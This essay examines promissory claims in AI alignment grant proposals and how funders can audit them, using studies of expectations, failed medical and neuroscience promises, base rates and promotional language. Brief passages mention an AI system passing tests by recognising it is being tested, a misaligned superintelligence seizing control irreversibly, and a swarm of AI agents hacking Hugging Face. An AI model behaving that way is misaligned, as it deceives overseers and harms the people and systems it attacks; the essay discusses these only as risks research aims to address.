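# Promissory claims in AI safety research proposals and how funders can audit them

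## How promises work in research funding, and why alignment promises are hard to check

A promissory claim is a statement about what research will achieve, made to win money, staff or permission before the result exists. Researchers in every science make such claims. AI alignment is the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue what their developers or users intend, even when the systems are more capable than people. In this field, the promise can go far beyond the proposed work. The promised result is often safe AI beyond human ability, while the proposed work is a study that a few people can finish in a year or two. To find out whether the study supports the promise, a funder needs an audit, which here means a structured check of a research claim.

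An invented pitch shows the usual shape:

> "In a pilot study, our probe of a small language model's internal activity caught nine in ten of the false answers we had trained the model to give. We will extend the probe to larger models. Since a superintelligent system that cannot lie to its overseers cannot act against them unnoticed, this work will open the way to safe superintelligence."

The money would pay for an answer to a narrow subproblem, whether the probe catches trained-in falsehoods in larger models. The whole problem is safe superintelligence, the final outcome the pitch invokes. The clause beginning with "since" is the bridging argument, meaning the reasons for thinking that an answer to the subproblem advances the whole problem. The pitch depends almost entirely on this argument, which assumes that a detector for lies the researchers planted will also catch lies a model comes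 to tell on its own, that the detector will keep working on a system far more capable than any the team has tried, and that such a system could do no harm without lying. The pilot has no data on any of these assumptions. The team may still have described the pilot honestly and may sincerely believe the bridging argument.

### What "promissory" means

The word "promise" has caused quarrels because it sounds like an accusation. Nerlich (2017), in *Promises, promises, promises*, recounts one on Twitter about cooling the planet by geoengineering. The science policy scholar Jack Stilgoe described the researcher David Keith as promising that the technique would be cheap and technically easy. The writer Oliver Morton objected that "promise" implies a moral lapse if things turn out otherwise, and Keith was not sure what promise he was supposed to be making. Nerlich argues that they were using the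 word in two different senses. In ordinary speech a promise creates an obligation, but in science and technology studies, the social science of how research and innovation work, it means potential, as in "a promising student", even if nobody has pledged anything.

"Promissory" has that second sense here, so calling a claim promissory does not mean it is dishonest. A grant proposal is a little promissory in both senses, though. The team in the invented pitch would owe its funder the study on larger models but not safe superintelligence, and no funder would ask for the money back if superintelligence turned out badly.

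### How a promise becomes a requirement

The sociology of expectations studies what statements about the future do in the present. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, describe this as a shift from "looking into the future to looking at the future". Drawing on Harro van Lente, they observe that technological promises "mobilise attention, guide efforts and legitimate actions". People usually act on such a promise, or explain why they have not, without waiting to see whether it comes true.

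Van Lente and his colleague Arie Rip worked this out by studying membranes, thin barriers that separate mixtures by letting some substances through and holding others back. In van Lente's account, a social world formed around membranes while the technology was still mostly a possibility. Borup and Konrad (2004) describe the mechanism, called the promise-requirement cycle, in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*. A promise starts as a diffuse picture of a possible world. Once enough people accept the picture, they derive requirements from it, which are specific functions somebody must deliver. The requirements then justify a protected space, usually a funded project, where researchers try to meet them. For membranes, the promise would be "membranes will transform industrial separation", which would lead to the requirement "we need membranes that survive industrial conditions" and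 then to a budget for making them. The results feed a new and more definite promise, and the cycle starts again. Van Lente saw something similar on a smaller scale inside the chemical company AKZO, where expectations both shaped the agenda of a single research project and shielded it.

The gap between promise and technology may narrow over several rounds, but Borup and Konrad add that it does not always do so. This matters to funders because a team can meet every requirement in the cycle even if the vision behind those requirements was wrong from the start. For example, if funders agree that safe superintelligence needs a lie detector, then "works on larger models" becomes a requirement. A team that meets it has succeeded by the cycle's standards, and nobody has to ask again whether lie detection was what mattered.

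Expectations can also be "performative", meaning that they help to bring about what they describe. This idea is central to *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (2006), by Borup, Brown and colleagues. A founding article of the field, which Nerlich quotes, attributes this effect to "attracting the interest of necessary allies" and building obligations between them. Joly, in *On the economics of techno-scientific promises*, compares it to a bank run, where the rumour of collapse causes the collapse. A technology that attracts early support gains trained users, complementary tools and lower costs, and becomes better because people chose it, while options without early support die out. Joly's example is farm research, where investment in transgenic plants locked out ecological methods that might have done a great deal of good. Joly and Le Renard (2021) add that promises can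 make a new technology look necessary. The popularity of a research agenda (a set of linked questions with a stated reason why answering them would help) is therefore weak evidence that the agenda was the right choice, because some of its later strength comes from the early promise.

### Comparing old futures with what came

Promising a result does not always bring it about. Brown and Michael studied xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs in human patients, by asking people in the field what they had once expected of it and what they now expected of newer fields. In the early 1990s, gene transfer seemed to offer a way to mark pig tissue with features of the human immune system. One British company expected clinical trials in 1996. A regulator recalled the belief that "we just had to get over hyperacute rejection", the immediate, violent immune attack on a foreign organ, and the rest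 would be easy. A commercial researcher also recalled the belief that pig organs would then behave like human ones. They did not, because there were other immune barriers to overcome.

This has the same structure as the invented pitch. Hyperacute rejection was the subproblem, a supply of organs was the whole problem, and the bridging argument was that solving the first would nearly solve the second. Surgeons have since transplanted gene-edited pig organs into living patients, so the promise now looks more late than empty. How an old promise is judged depends partly on when it is judged.

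Nearly everyone Brown and Michael interviewed told the same story of early hope and later disappointment. The lessons they drew from it are perhaps more useful to a funder than the story itself. They disagreed about whether stem cells, then the new hope, would also disappoint. A kidney surgeon thought they would not, because putting a pig kidney into a person goes "against basic biology" and using stem cells does not. A biotechnology researcher at the Roslin Institute, known for its work on cloning, expected stem cells to hit the "same brick walls" and blamed the competition for money, saying "the pressure is to hype".

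Brown and Michael explain the split using the "certainty trough", a pattern they borrow from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie. People who produce a piece of knowledge are unsure of it because they see its unresolved problems. Outsiders and rivals are also unsure, for their own reasons. People who use the knowledge but didn't produce it are the most confident. Researchers join this confident group while they are seeking investment, and Brown and Michael see no necessary contradiction in one person being doubtful as a producer and confident as a fundraiser. Their evidence is thin (they call it a "small fieldwork snapshot"), but the pattern applies directly to research funding, where funders are users of knowledge and researchers write proposals as fundraisers. A researcher may be much more doubtful in the lab than in the proposal, and it is worth checking whether that is the case.

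None of this justifies a rule that big promises fail. Brown and Michael warn against the circular argument that high hopes prove a field is young and that its youth proves disappointment is coming. New fields also need promises. In *Hope Against Hype*, Brown (2003) argues that people have to use promises to recruit investors, regulators and allies before there is anything to show them, and that they will "almost necessarily" exaggerate to do so. If a field's founders claimed only what they had already demonstrated, they would struggle to coordinate anybody.

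Brown complains that when a promise fails, its promoters can move on to the next field while patients, public agencies and investors bear the loss. The end can also come suddenly, because advocates have to promote a technology hardest when doubts about it are growing. This happened to xenotransplantation in Britain when the drug company Novartis withdrew its funding from the firm Imutran almost overnight, just as reports leaked that negative findings had been concealed.

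### Why alignment is a hard case

Joly says promises work at two levels. The broad claim supplies legitimacy, the reason to care about the work, and the specific project supplies credibility, the reason to think the team can do something. Specific projects are tested, but for very broad claims, Joly writes, there are "few ways to assess their validity". Alignment proposals fit this division closely. The goal of safe superintelligence makes the work matter, and a tidy result on a small model makes the team believable. That result can easily make the larger claim seem more credible to a reader too.

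Alignment promises are harder to check than promises about xenotransplantation. Surgeons can see whether a graft survives or the body rejects it, and a team that fails can try again with the next graft. The system that an alignment promise concerns does not exist yet. Researchers sensibly test their methods on present models, but they still need a bridging argument to show that the findings carry over to a system more capable than its testers. Such a system might also behave well in a test because it recognises that it is being tested.

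There may also be only one trial. Some alignment researchers think a misaligned superintelligence could take control irreversibly, in which case nobody could learn from the first serious failure and fund a different agenda. Others expect a run of smaller failures from which people can learn, and they have some evidence. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a hub where developers share models, and OpenAI brought in outside analysts to study what had happened. How much such studies help depends on whether the large failure would resemble the small ones. Even if the outcome were good, funders could not tell from one safe system which of several hundred grants made it safe, or whether it would have been safe without any of them.

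Researchers also disagree about the aim of alignment. Some want a system that does what its developer intends. Others want one that serves people in general, because a system that does what its developer intends would be a disaster if the developer intended harm. A third group would settle for containing a system so that it could not act on bad goals. A result can be real progress toward one of these aims and irrelevant to another, so a funder has to write down the whole problem before asking whether a project advances it.

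Because no one can yet observe whether alignment research has led to safe superintelligence, people judge it by other signs. In an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Alexander Berger, who runs the largest funder in the field, says its early bets on AI safety have "aged really well and look quite prescient". After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI called in two outside groups, including Redwood Research, which Berger's organisation helped to start. This is good evidence that the funder worried about the right thing early and helped build an organisation others find useful, but much weaker evidence that any particular research agenda has brought safe superintelligence closer.

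Manifund, a platform for small, fast AI safety grants, uses later funding to value an early grant. In 2023 it helped direct $143,000 to Timaeus, a new research group that later merged into an organisation that received a $160 million grant. Manifund treats the early grant like a stake in a start-up and values it at $7.6 million today, more than its entire regranting budget to date. This valuation depends on the next funder's decision, and if that funder was also relying on a promise, neither funder's judgement is a check on the other's.

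### Who pays for alignment research

That larger grant came from Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. It funds global health and animal welfare as well as AI safety. Berger (2026) writes in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that it gave over $1 billion in 2025, more than half as much again as the year before, and Smith reports that it is on track to give $2 billion in 2026. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a university centre on philanthropy, that over $200 million of the 2025 total came from other donors.

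The table gives rough figures for AI safety alone, based on published grants and funders' announcements. Several of the 2026 figures are extrapolated from part of the year.

| Funder | AI safety giving, 2025 | Expected, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | about $400 million | about $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises large donors | over $60 million | about $350 million |
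| OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | none | about $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit | about $30 million | about $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed by Jaan Tallinn | about $35 million | $20–40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | about $10 million | about $20 million |

Together these come to a little over half a billion dollars in 2025 and perhaps $1.75 billion in 2026, with some double counting where one funder's money passes through another. Besides alignment, "AI safety" includes policy work and, at the OpenAI Foundation, biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people. Less is therefore available for alignment research, but the totals do not show how much less.

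Small funds and regrantors are at the other end of the scale. Regrantors are individuals who receive a budget and give it away on their own judgement. Thirteen regrantors gave away $2 million through Manifund in 2025. The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000, many of them to people working alone. Coefficient's $160 million grant is eighty times the whole regranting pool for 2025, so the two kinds of funder cannot sensibly run the same audit. Even a negligently thin review of the large grant would cost more than the $7,200 one regrantor paid for five weeks of a researcher's time.

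Governments also fund alignment research, through AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States and elsewhere, and through grant programmes such as the Alignment Project, which the British institute leads. Berger told Smith that the institutes have had trouble keeping staff, which he sees as a reason for philanthropy to build expertise that regulators can hire later. AI companies employ their own alignment researchers. Promises made there go to managers, investors and the public, often without anything like a grant proposal.

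### The $40 billion projection

Much more philanthropic money may be on the way, perhaps $40 billion a year, but that estimate covers giving to every cause, from vaccines to farm animals, and not only AI safety. It comes from Berger's interview with Smith. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe had estimated that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Berger reasoned that if the donors spend a tenth of that each year, which is $37 billion, the result is "$40-ish billion", or four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Berger also put the sum at under a tenth of all American philanthropy. That is correct, since $40 billion is about 6.5 per cent of the $617.2 billion that Fortune (2026) gives as total US charitable giving in 2025.

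The body of Stan (2026), *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, correctly reports the $40 billion a year as money for American philanthropy, but the title refers to a funding wave for AI safety. A hurried reader could think that alignment researchers are about to share the full amount.

The estimate is uncertain even as a forecast for all causes. Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* cites a range from Ransohoff of $37 billion to $100 billion a year. The estimate is also proportional to the assumed rate of spending. If donors gave away 5 per cent a year instead of 10, the same $370 billion would yield $18.5 billion a year. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, which introduces a debate between Berger and the political theorist Rob Reich, the editors ask whether there are enough talented people to absorb the money. Both stock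 market listings were still plans when Berger gave the interview, and even a completed listing would not determine how fast the shareholders will give or to what. Asked how large Coefficient might become, Berger said "we have basically no idea what the future would bring".

The forecast is already having the effect that van Lente said promises have. Manifund cites the expected wave, and a shortage of good projects to absorb it, as a reason to give Manifund money now. Stan points out that if the wave comes, the budget for independent scrutiny of AI companies will rise and fall with those companies' share prices. Some of the people paying to have alignment promises checked would then owe their fortunes to the companies making those promises.

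## Looking up how comparable promises turned out

Before reading a proposal closely, a funder can look up the base rate, which is the share of comparable past promises that came true. Looking it up first gives the funder a good starting estimate, because someone who has already read the proposal's story will easily think of reasons why this case is special.

There is no base rate for safe superintelligence because there are no past cases, so the funder has to restate the promise as an observable outcome with a deadline. For the lie-detecting probe in the invented pitch, that might be "within ten years, at least one AI company will rely on this probe to catch lies its models tell unprompted". The funder then chooses a class of past promises, using only features that were visible when the promises were made, and counts how many came true and how long they took. Finally, the funder adjusts for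 anything unusual about the new case. The funder cannot learn from this count whether such a probe would make a superintelligence safe.

### What became of 101 medical promises

The most useful count comes from medicine. *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis, 2003) found 101 articles from 1979 to 1983, in six leading journals including *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell*, that clearly promised a new way to treat or prevent disease. It then checked what had become of each promise by October 2002.

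| Stage reached | Number | Share of all 101 | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear promise in a leading journal | 101 | 100% | – |
| At least one published randomised trial | 27 | 27% | 27% |
| At least one trial with a favourable result | 19 | 19% | 70% |
| Licensed for clinical use | 5 | 5% | 26% |
| Extensive clinical use | 1 | 1% | 20% |

The base rate is about 5 per cent if "came true" means a licensed treatment, and 1 per cent if it means a treatment that doctors use widely. Both figures are rough because there were so few successes. If the 101 papers are treated as a random sample of a larger class, the 95 per cent confidence interval for licensing runs from about 2 to 11 per cent.

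Most of the promises were never refuted in patients, because 74 of them had not reached a published randomised trial. Ioannidis (2004), in *Materializing research promises*, gives two possible explanations. Medicine may have followed up sound discoveries badly, or the scientists may have claimed too much too early, when they traced diseases to one or a few biological pathways. Those diseases later turned out to involve dozens or hundreds of genes. A funder would want to know which explanation is right, because money for follow-up work helps only in the first case.

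A technology with no published human study after 10 to 12 years was unlikely to get one later. So a funder who hears in year fifteen that such a technology is about to reach practice has some reason for doubt, at least in medicine.

The study also shows how adjustment can go wrong. Industry involvement was the strongest predictor of human testing, and technologies with an industry author on the original paper reached it about eight times as fast (the confidence interval runs from 3 to 19). That figure measures speed to human testing, not how often a technology was licensed, so it would be a mistake to multiply the 5 per cent by eight and give any company-backed project a 40 per cent chance. Companies may also have joined projects that already looked likely to work. An AI company's name on an alignment paper might also be a good sign, since the company could deploy the method itself, but the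 medical figure doesn't measure how good a sign it is.

Reaching the next stage of testing is also weak evidence that an idea is promising. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings*, in which Ioannidis returned to the 101 papers, describes a review of 1,026 stroke drugs that researchers had tried in animals. The drugs that went on to human testing had shrunk the damaged brain area in animals by about as much as the drugs that did not, so the selection process does not seem to have picked the better ones.

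### Nanomedicine and the leaky tumour

A funder can't learn from a base rate how a promise fails, so they also need to study cases. In 1986 the pharmacologists Matsumura and Maeda observed that a cancer drug attached to a polymer built up in mouse tumours. They proposed that a tumour's leaky blood vessels let large molecules out into the tissue and that its poor drainage keeps them there. If so, particles of the right size would build up in tumours without molecular targeting. This is called the enhanced permeability and retention (EPR) effect, and *‘Nano scale [is] magic scale’* (Rasmussen and Kuch, 2026) describes how it became the main basis for nanomedicine's promise.

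The evidence was weak from the start. According to Kuch's *When the Spell Breaks*, the EPR effect worked reliably only in particular tumours transplanted into particular mice. By 1992 the pharmacologist Len Seymour was writing about discouraging results with liposomes, tiny fatty capsules that carry drugs. In 2000 the United States announced its National Nanotechnology Initiative, whose spending grew from roughly $500 million in 2001 to nearly $2 billion a year by 2010. That money covered all of nanotechnology, but drug-delivery researchers could get some of it by calling their work nanomedicine. Kuch estimates that EPR came to underpin more than a third of nanomedicine's overall worth.

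BIND Therapeutics, founded in 2006, held many patents that depended on EPR. In its first human trials, two of three patients showed some response on indirect measures, which was enough to justify three larger trials and a jump in the company's valuation. The larger trials showed little or no benefit, and BIND filed for bankruptcy in 2016. That year, the drug delivery scientist Fabienne Danhier concluded that EPR "works in rodents but not in humans".

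That verdict was too harsh. *The Translational Paradox of Cancer Nanomedicine* reports that the effect occurs in some patients but not all, and can differ between two tumours in the same person. *Bioinspired and Biomimetic Nanomedicines for Targeted Cancer Therapy* cites a study in which 87.8 per cent of human kidney tumours showed a considerable effect. BIND's collapse is not very strong evidence by itself either, because, as Kuch acknowledges, many promising cancer drugs fail at that stage.

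The bridging argument rested on two claims: that particles that gather in mouse tumours will also gather in patients' tumours, and that patients will do better as a result. Researchers could have tested the first claim by measuring drug levels in tumours from patients with many kinds of cancer. By the late 1990s, they had tested both claims in Kaposi's sarcoma, which ought to suit the theory because it arises from blood vessels. *Overcoming Physiological Barriers to Nanoparticle Delivery* reports that the lesions took up more of the drug doxorubicin when patients received it in coated liposomes, but the patients did not live longer. So a funder in 2000 had good reason to ask for a survey of human tumours before paying for products that depended on particles gathering in them.

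A broad survey, mostly of animal studies, came much later. *Analysis of nanoparticle delivery to tumours* (Wilhelm, Tavares and colleagues, 2016) reviewed ten years of publications and found that a median of 0.7 per cent of injected particles reached the tumour. Other experts objected that this measure ignores how much active drug arrives. The debate was useful, but it came thirty years after the original claim. *Nanomedicine for the poor* attributes the delay to money, arguing that critics began to air their doubts only after the first excitement had passed and filled "many a coffer". Kuch gives a similar explanation without accusing anyone of fraud. Hardly anyone gained by checking, because scientists needed grants, universities wanted patents and officials needed successes to show Congress.

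### The Human Brain Project

In 2005 the neuroscientist Henry Markram launched the Blue Brain Project, which set out to simulate a column of about 100,000 neurons in rat cortex. In *Out of the Blue* (Lehrer, 2008), he said the column was running and added, "Now we just have to scale it up." He also predicted that in ten years the computer "will be talking to us". In his 2009 talk *Supercomputing the brain's secrets*, he called the rodent work a proof of concept for a detailed, realistic model of the human brain.

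The European Commission chose Markram's much larger Human Brain Project in January 2013 for a ten-year programme worth up to €1 billion. While the project was still competing for the funding, Scientific American's *A Countdown to a Digital Simulation of Every Last Neuron* described the aim as a working model accurate "from the whole brain down to the level of molecules". The formal proposal was more cautious, offering a computing infrastructure for brain research that would "ultimately" emulate what the brain can do.

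Within a year, the Human Brain Project's leaders planned to drop cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces thought and behaviour, along with 18 laboratories. On 7 July 2014, neuroscientists published the *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014), calling the approach "overly narrow" and pledging to boycott the project's partner funding unless the Commission reformed it. More than 750 people had signed by September. One signatory, Zach Mainen, complained in Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Threaten to Boycott the Human Brain Project* that the project had no realistic plan for understanding brain function, "contrary to how it was sold".

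A mediation committee largely agreed with the critics in March 2015. World Economic Forum's *What will we learn from the Human Brain Project* (2015) quotes the committee's finding that the project was "overly ambitious in relation to the simulation of the whole human brain". The committee also wanted the simulation broken into smaller, better-defined pieces, according to Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project* (2015). The project replaced its leadership, brought cognitive neuroscience back and devoted a growing share of its effort to EBRAINS, a shared platform of brain data, atlases and simulation tools.

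The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023 without a simulated human brain. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* puts its total funding at €607 million, including €406 million from the EU. The official evaluation, *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), attributes the full €607 million to the EU. In this favourable evaluation, the panel praises a detailed brain atlas and personalised brain models that surgeons were testing in a trial of epilepsy patients. It reports that the project exceeded 9 of its 15 performance indicators, particularly those that counted institutions using or contributing to EBRAINS. It also concedes that linking the brain's smallest parts to behaviour "is still in its early phase".

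The project delivered the research infrastructure that its evaluators took to be the objective, but it did not simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade, as Markram had said it could. Someone compiling a base rate should score the promise that won the money, using wording recorded at the time. Here that was arguably the simulation. The neuroscientist Timothy O'Leary doubts that the project would have been funded without "some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal".

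The bridging argument was that a simulation of a small piece of rat cortex could grow into a simulation of a human brain, and that this would explain how the brain works. The claim about explanation was testable once the simulated column of rat cortex was running, about five years before the award. The Commission could have asked whether the simulation had predicted anything about a real rat brain that experiments then confirmed and that a simpler model would have missed. In 2014 Frégnac and Laurent still complained, in *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?*, that the simulations had no biological hypotheses to test and that scientists lacked the map of neural connections needed to guide them. The project's supporters expected to fill such gaps as they went along, which is a reasonable way to build a tool but means that no gap in the model ever counts as a failure.

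### Choosing the class

Supporters of the Human Brain Project pointed out that biologists had once criticised the Human Genome Project too, and that it had proved them wrong. Richard Frackowiak, one of the brain project's directors, called it "a CERN for the brain", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Frégnac and Laurent rejected both comparisons. They argued that the genome project had well-defined goals and mostly technological obstacles, and that CERN runs shared instruments that test carefully constructed hypotheses. Neither side counted how often similar projects had succeeded, but working out what made an old project succeed and checking whether the new one has it is a good way to argue about whether they belong in the same class.

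Kuch's own comparison with AI fails that check. He likens AI "scaling laws", the regular improvement of models with more data and computing power, to EPR, the leaky-vessel effect, because both organised research and justified huge investments. But the evidence behind the two is very different, since AI models kept getting more capable as developers scaled them up, whereas EPR did not carry over reliably from mice to patients.

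Nanomedicine and the Human Brain Project are also poor cases for estimating a base rate because people study them because they went wrong. A funder who averaged the famous cases would conclude that nearly everything fails. Starting from famous successes causes the opposite error. In the 1970s Comroe and Dripps worked backwards from major medical advances and found that 40 per cent of the essential papers had not been clinically oriented. *Is the use of sentient animals in basic research justifiable?* reports that Grant and colleagues tried to repeat this, got between 2 and 21 per cent for basic research, and called the original method "not repeatable, reliable, or valid". Even if the 40 per cent figure were correct, it would not measure how often promises succeed. If 40 of 100 advances came from basic research, but basic researchers had made 4,000 promises, the success rate would be 1 per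 cent. Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues avoided both errors by choosing the journals and years first and then following every clear promise they found.

Their figures may still be a poor guide to AI. A drug has to get through years of trials and licensing, while a company can add a lie detector to its software in weeks, so 5 per cent could be much too low. But adoption by an AI company is weaker evidence of success than a drug licence, because regulators check that a drug works before licensing it, while a company might adopt a detector that doesn't work.

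A count of AI promises would be better, but nobody seems to have published one like the medical study. A funder could make a small one from the interpretability papers at one conference a few years ago, in which researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. The funder would pick out every paper that promised a practical use and have two people score the results separately. Many alignment promises are too recent to judge, and the scorers should list these as pending, not as failures. Few alignment promises come with a deadline, though OpenAI's 2023 Superalignment promise did. Funders could also use records of their own grants.

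Some promises also come true because people act on them, so a past success rate partly reflects how much support the promises attracted. A large funder's own grant may therefore change the odds. Support has more effect on whether companies adopt a method than on whether the method works; for example, billions of dollars did not make human tumours leak like the ones in mice.

### When two classes disagree

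Suppose the team with the probe asks for $200,000, and the funder would pay up to $2 million for a detector that a company ends up relying on. The grant breaks even at a 10 per cent chance of success.

One programme officer compares the pitch with the 101 medical papers, because it is also an early result from an artificial setting with practical use promised for later. Her estimate is 5 in 101, or about 5 per cent, which makes the grant worth about $100,000, and she would refuse it. Her colleague compares it with the 19 technologies that had a favourable trial, five of which won a licence, because the probe has already passed a controlled test. His estimate is 26 per cent, which makes the grant worth about $526,000, and he would fund it. Both comparisons are defensible, but neither officer should be very confident, since the 95 per cent interval around 5 in 19 runs from about 9 to 51 per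 cent.

The two officers should first check whether their disagreement affects the decision. If the team wanted $20,000, the grant would break even at a 1 per cent chance of success, and both would fund it. If it wanted $800,000, the grant would break even at 40 per cent, and both would refuse. At $200,000 the break-even chance is 10 per cent, and their estimates lead to different decisions. They could average the estimates to get about 16 per cent and fund the grant, but they would still not know whether catching planted lies in a small model is more like curing a mouse or curing a patient.

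It may be possible to pay for a trial that shows which class fits. Suppose $20,000 would cover testing the probe on lies nobody planted, in a larger model that another team built. A pass would mean that his class fits, and a failure would mean that hers does. If they give the probe a one in four chance of passing, funding the whole project now has a 10.3 per cent chance of success and an expected gain of about $6,000. Running the trial first, and paying the $200,000 only after a pass, has an expected gain of about $62,000. A real trial would not settle the question so clearly, but running it first is still the better choice as long as a pass raises the project's estimated chance of success above about 15 per cent.

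When no cheap trial is available, the officers have to decide how much weight each class deserves and write the weights down before they read the rest of the proposal. In this example, the grant breaks even when his class gets about 24 per cent of the weight.

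## Reading the wording of a proposal

After writing down a base rate, the funder can start on the proposal. Most readers first notice the promotional language, which is praise such as "groundbreaking" or "transformative" that could be deleted without losing any information. Linguists have counted this language in hundreds of thousands of grant applications, and funders can use the counts to learn how their own rules affect what applicants write. The counts are much less useful for judging a single proposal, where the verbs matter more.

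### How researchers count praise

Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022), in *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts*, built the standard list of promotional words from 901,717 abstracts of applications that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded between 1985 and 2020. They found 1,888 adjectives whose frequency had changed between the first year and the last. Two of them separately read sample sentences from 2020 and counted a use as promotional if they could delete the adjective, or replace it with a neutral one, without altering the information. An adjective went on the list if more than 30 per cent of its uses were promotional. The two readers agreed well (a kappa of 0.82, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and ended up with 139 words, from "groundbreaking" and "stellar" to "robust", "key" and "scientific". A text's score is the share of its words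 that are on the list.

The share of abstracts containing at least one word on the list rose from 72 per cent in 1985 to 97 per cent in 2020. The words' share of the text roughly doubled, from about 0.6 to 1.3 per cent. Millar and colleagues reported a mean rise of 1,378 per cent, but that is the average growth of 130 separate words, some of which hardly anyone used in 1985. *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) repeats the figure as if it were the growth in the total. Even the doubling may be a little too high, because readers who judged words by their use in 2020 would have missed praise that had gone out of fashion by then.

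The score is a poor guide to any one proposal. The invented pitch for a lie-detecting probe contains none of the 139 words, yet it promises safe superintelligence. The score is also likely to overcount in AI, where "robust" and "scalable" are often technical terms. "Scalable oversight", for example, usually means research on supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) applied Millar's categories to abstracts from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. It found that the rate rose from 1.10 to 1.69 words per hundred between 2015 and 2024, far faster than in preprints from other fields, but some of the rise could be technical vocabulary.

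Batalo, Shimomoto and Millar (2025), in *Hype or not?*, tried to judge the words in context. Three annotators read 550 sentences from NIH abstracts, 50 for each of 11 words about novelty, and put each word through six questions:

1. Does the word praise anything? ("First" in "the first step" does not.)
2. Is it an exaggeration by nature, like "revolutionary"?
3. Could a reader delete it without losing information?
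4. Does another word amplify it, as in "truly novel"?
5. Does it stand beside other praise, as in "innovative and creative"?
6. If the answer is still unclear, is the rest of the sentence promotional?

"Novel" was praise in 36 per cent of its uses, "innovative" in 82 per cent, and "groundbreaking" in 100 per cent, though the second question guarantees that last result. The annotators initially disagreed about 119 of the 550 sentences and never resolved 13 of them.

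### What funders ask for

Funders use this style too. In a second 2022 paper, *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype)*, Millar and colleagues searched 16,495 of the NIH's own calls for applications. They found 138 of the 139 words, and the rate of use rose by 41 per cent between 1992 and 2020. For 55 of the words, use in the calls tracked use in applications. In *Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts of Publications*, Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2023) found that 133 of the words had also become more common in 2,394,480 abstracts of published NIH-funded research. The 2023 paper quotes a 2020 call that invited such language by asking applicants how they would "maintain a trajectory of creative, groundbreaking, paradigm-shifting, or transformative research".

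Two series that both climb for thirty years will correlate whatever the cause, so these studies are weak evidence that the calls changed the applications. NIH staff may have picked up the words from applicants. Competition for funding is another possible cause. *The Way We Ask for Money* (Serrano Velarde, 2018) compared 80 successful proposals that chemists and political scientists sent to Germany's main research funder between 1975 and 2005. In 1985 a political scientist could still tell the funder that an open research strategy was "an absolute necessity". During the 1990s applicants in both fields began to list expected results and explain why the project would succeed, and chemists began to avoid words associated with failure. The funder's guidelines had barely changed since 1977, but the share of applications it funded had fallen. The study covers only ten proposals per field in each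 sampled year, and no rejected ones, so it can't show that competition caused the change, but it suggests that applicants can start promising more without the funder asking them to.

From 2009 the British research councils required applicants to attach a two-page "Pathways to Impact" statement and a summary of who outside academia would benefit and how, as University of Manchester's *Changes to UKRI Pathways to Impact* explains. Applicants therefore had to describe the effects of research they had not yet done. For *Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact?*, Chubb and Watermeyer interviewed 50 academics in Britain and Australia about writing such statements. Interviewees described embellishing the benefits to win funding, a practice Chubb and Watermeyer (2016) named in the title of a post about the study, *Impact sensationalism*. The interviews show that some academics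 knew their claims were inflated and saw this as part of the job, though 50 interviews cannot establish how common this was.

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which had taken over the councils, dropped the attachment in March 2020 but said that impact would remain a core consideration in applications, so applicants still had an incentive to promise it. Watermeyer (2020), in *Impact ‘agenda’ or impact ‘phantom’?*, saw a chance to replace the old regime with something more meaningful. Two years later, Research Professional News reported that UKRI was consulting on the role of impact in proposals and planning a reference guide to maximising it. The Dutch national funder has meanwhile made impact plans mandatory. Gaillard, in *Promising Impact*, compares applications before and after that change and argues that such requirements can reward systematic overpromising.

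An alignment funder could easily make the same mistake. If it asks how a project will lead to safe superintelligence, every applicant will answer, including those who chose the project for other reasons. A theory of change written to please the funder has the same weakness. The funder should let applicants write "we do not know whether this will work on more capable systems" and tell them that this answer will not get the application rejected.

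### Whether praise wins grants

Millar and colleagues had no rejected applications, so they could not tell whether praise helps an application get funded. Two studies by a single research team could test this. *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science* (Peng, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) analysed the full text of 16,730 funded and rejected proposals. Most were submitted to the Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark, and the rest to the NIH and the US National Science Foundation (NSF). The second study, by Qiu and colleagues, used 9,096 Novo Nordisk and 2,439 NIH applications. The two samples probably overlap a good deal, so the second study does not independently confirm the first.

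Qiu and colleagues estimated how the odds of funding changed with the share of promotional words in a proposal, after controlling for factors such as the applicant's publications, citations and earlier grants. Each extra percentage point of promotional words was associated with 1.51 times the odds of funding at the NIH (95 per cent confidence interval 1.10 to 2.11) and 1.47 times the odds at Novo Nordisk (1.25 to 1.71). The average proposal has about 1 per cent, so one extra point would roughly double its share of promotional words.

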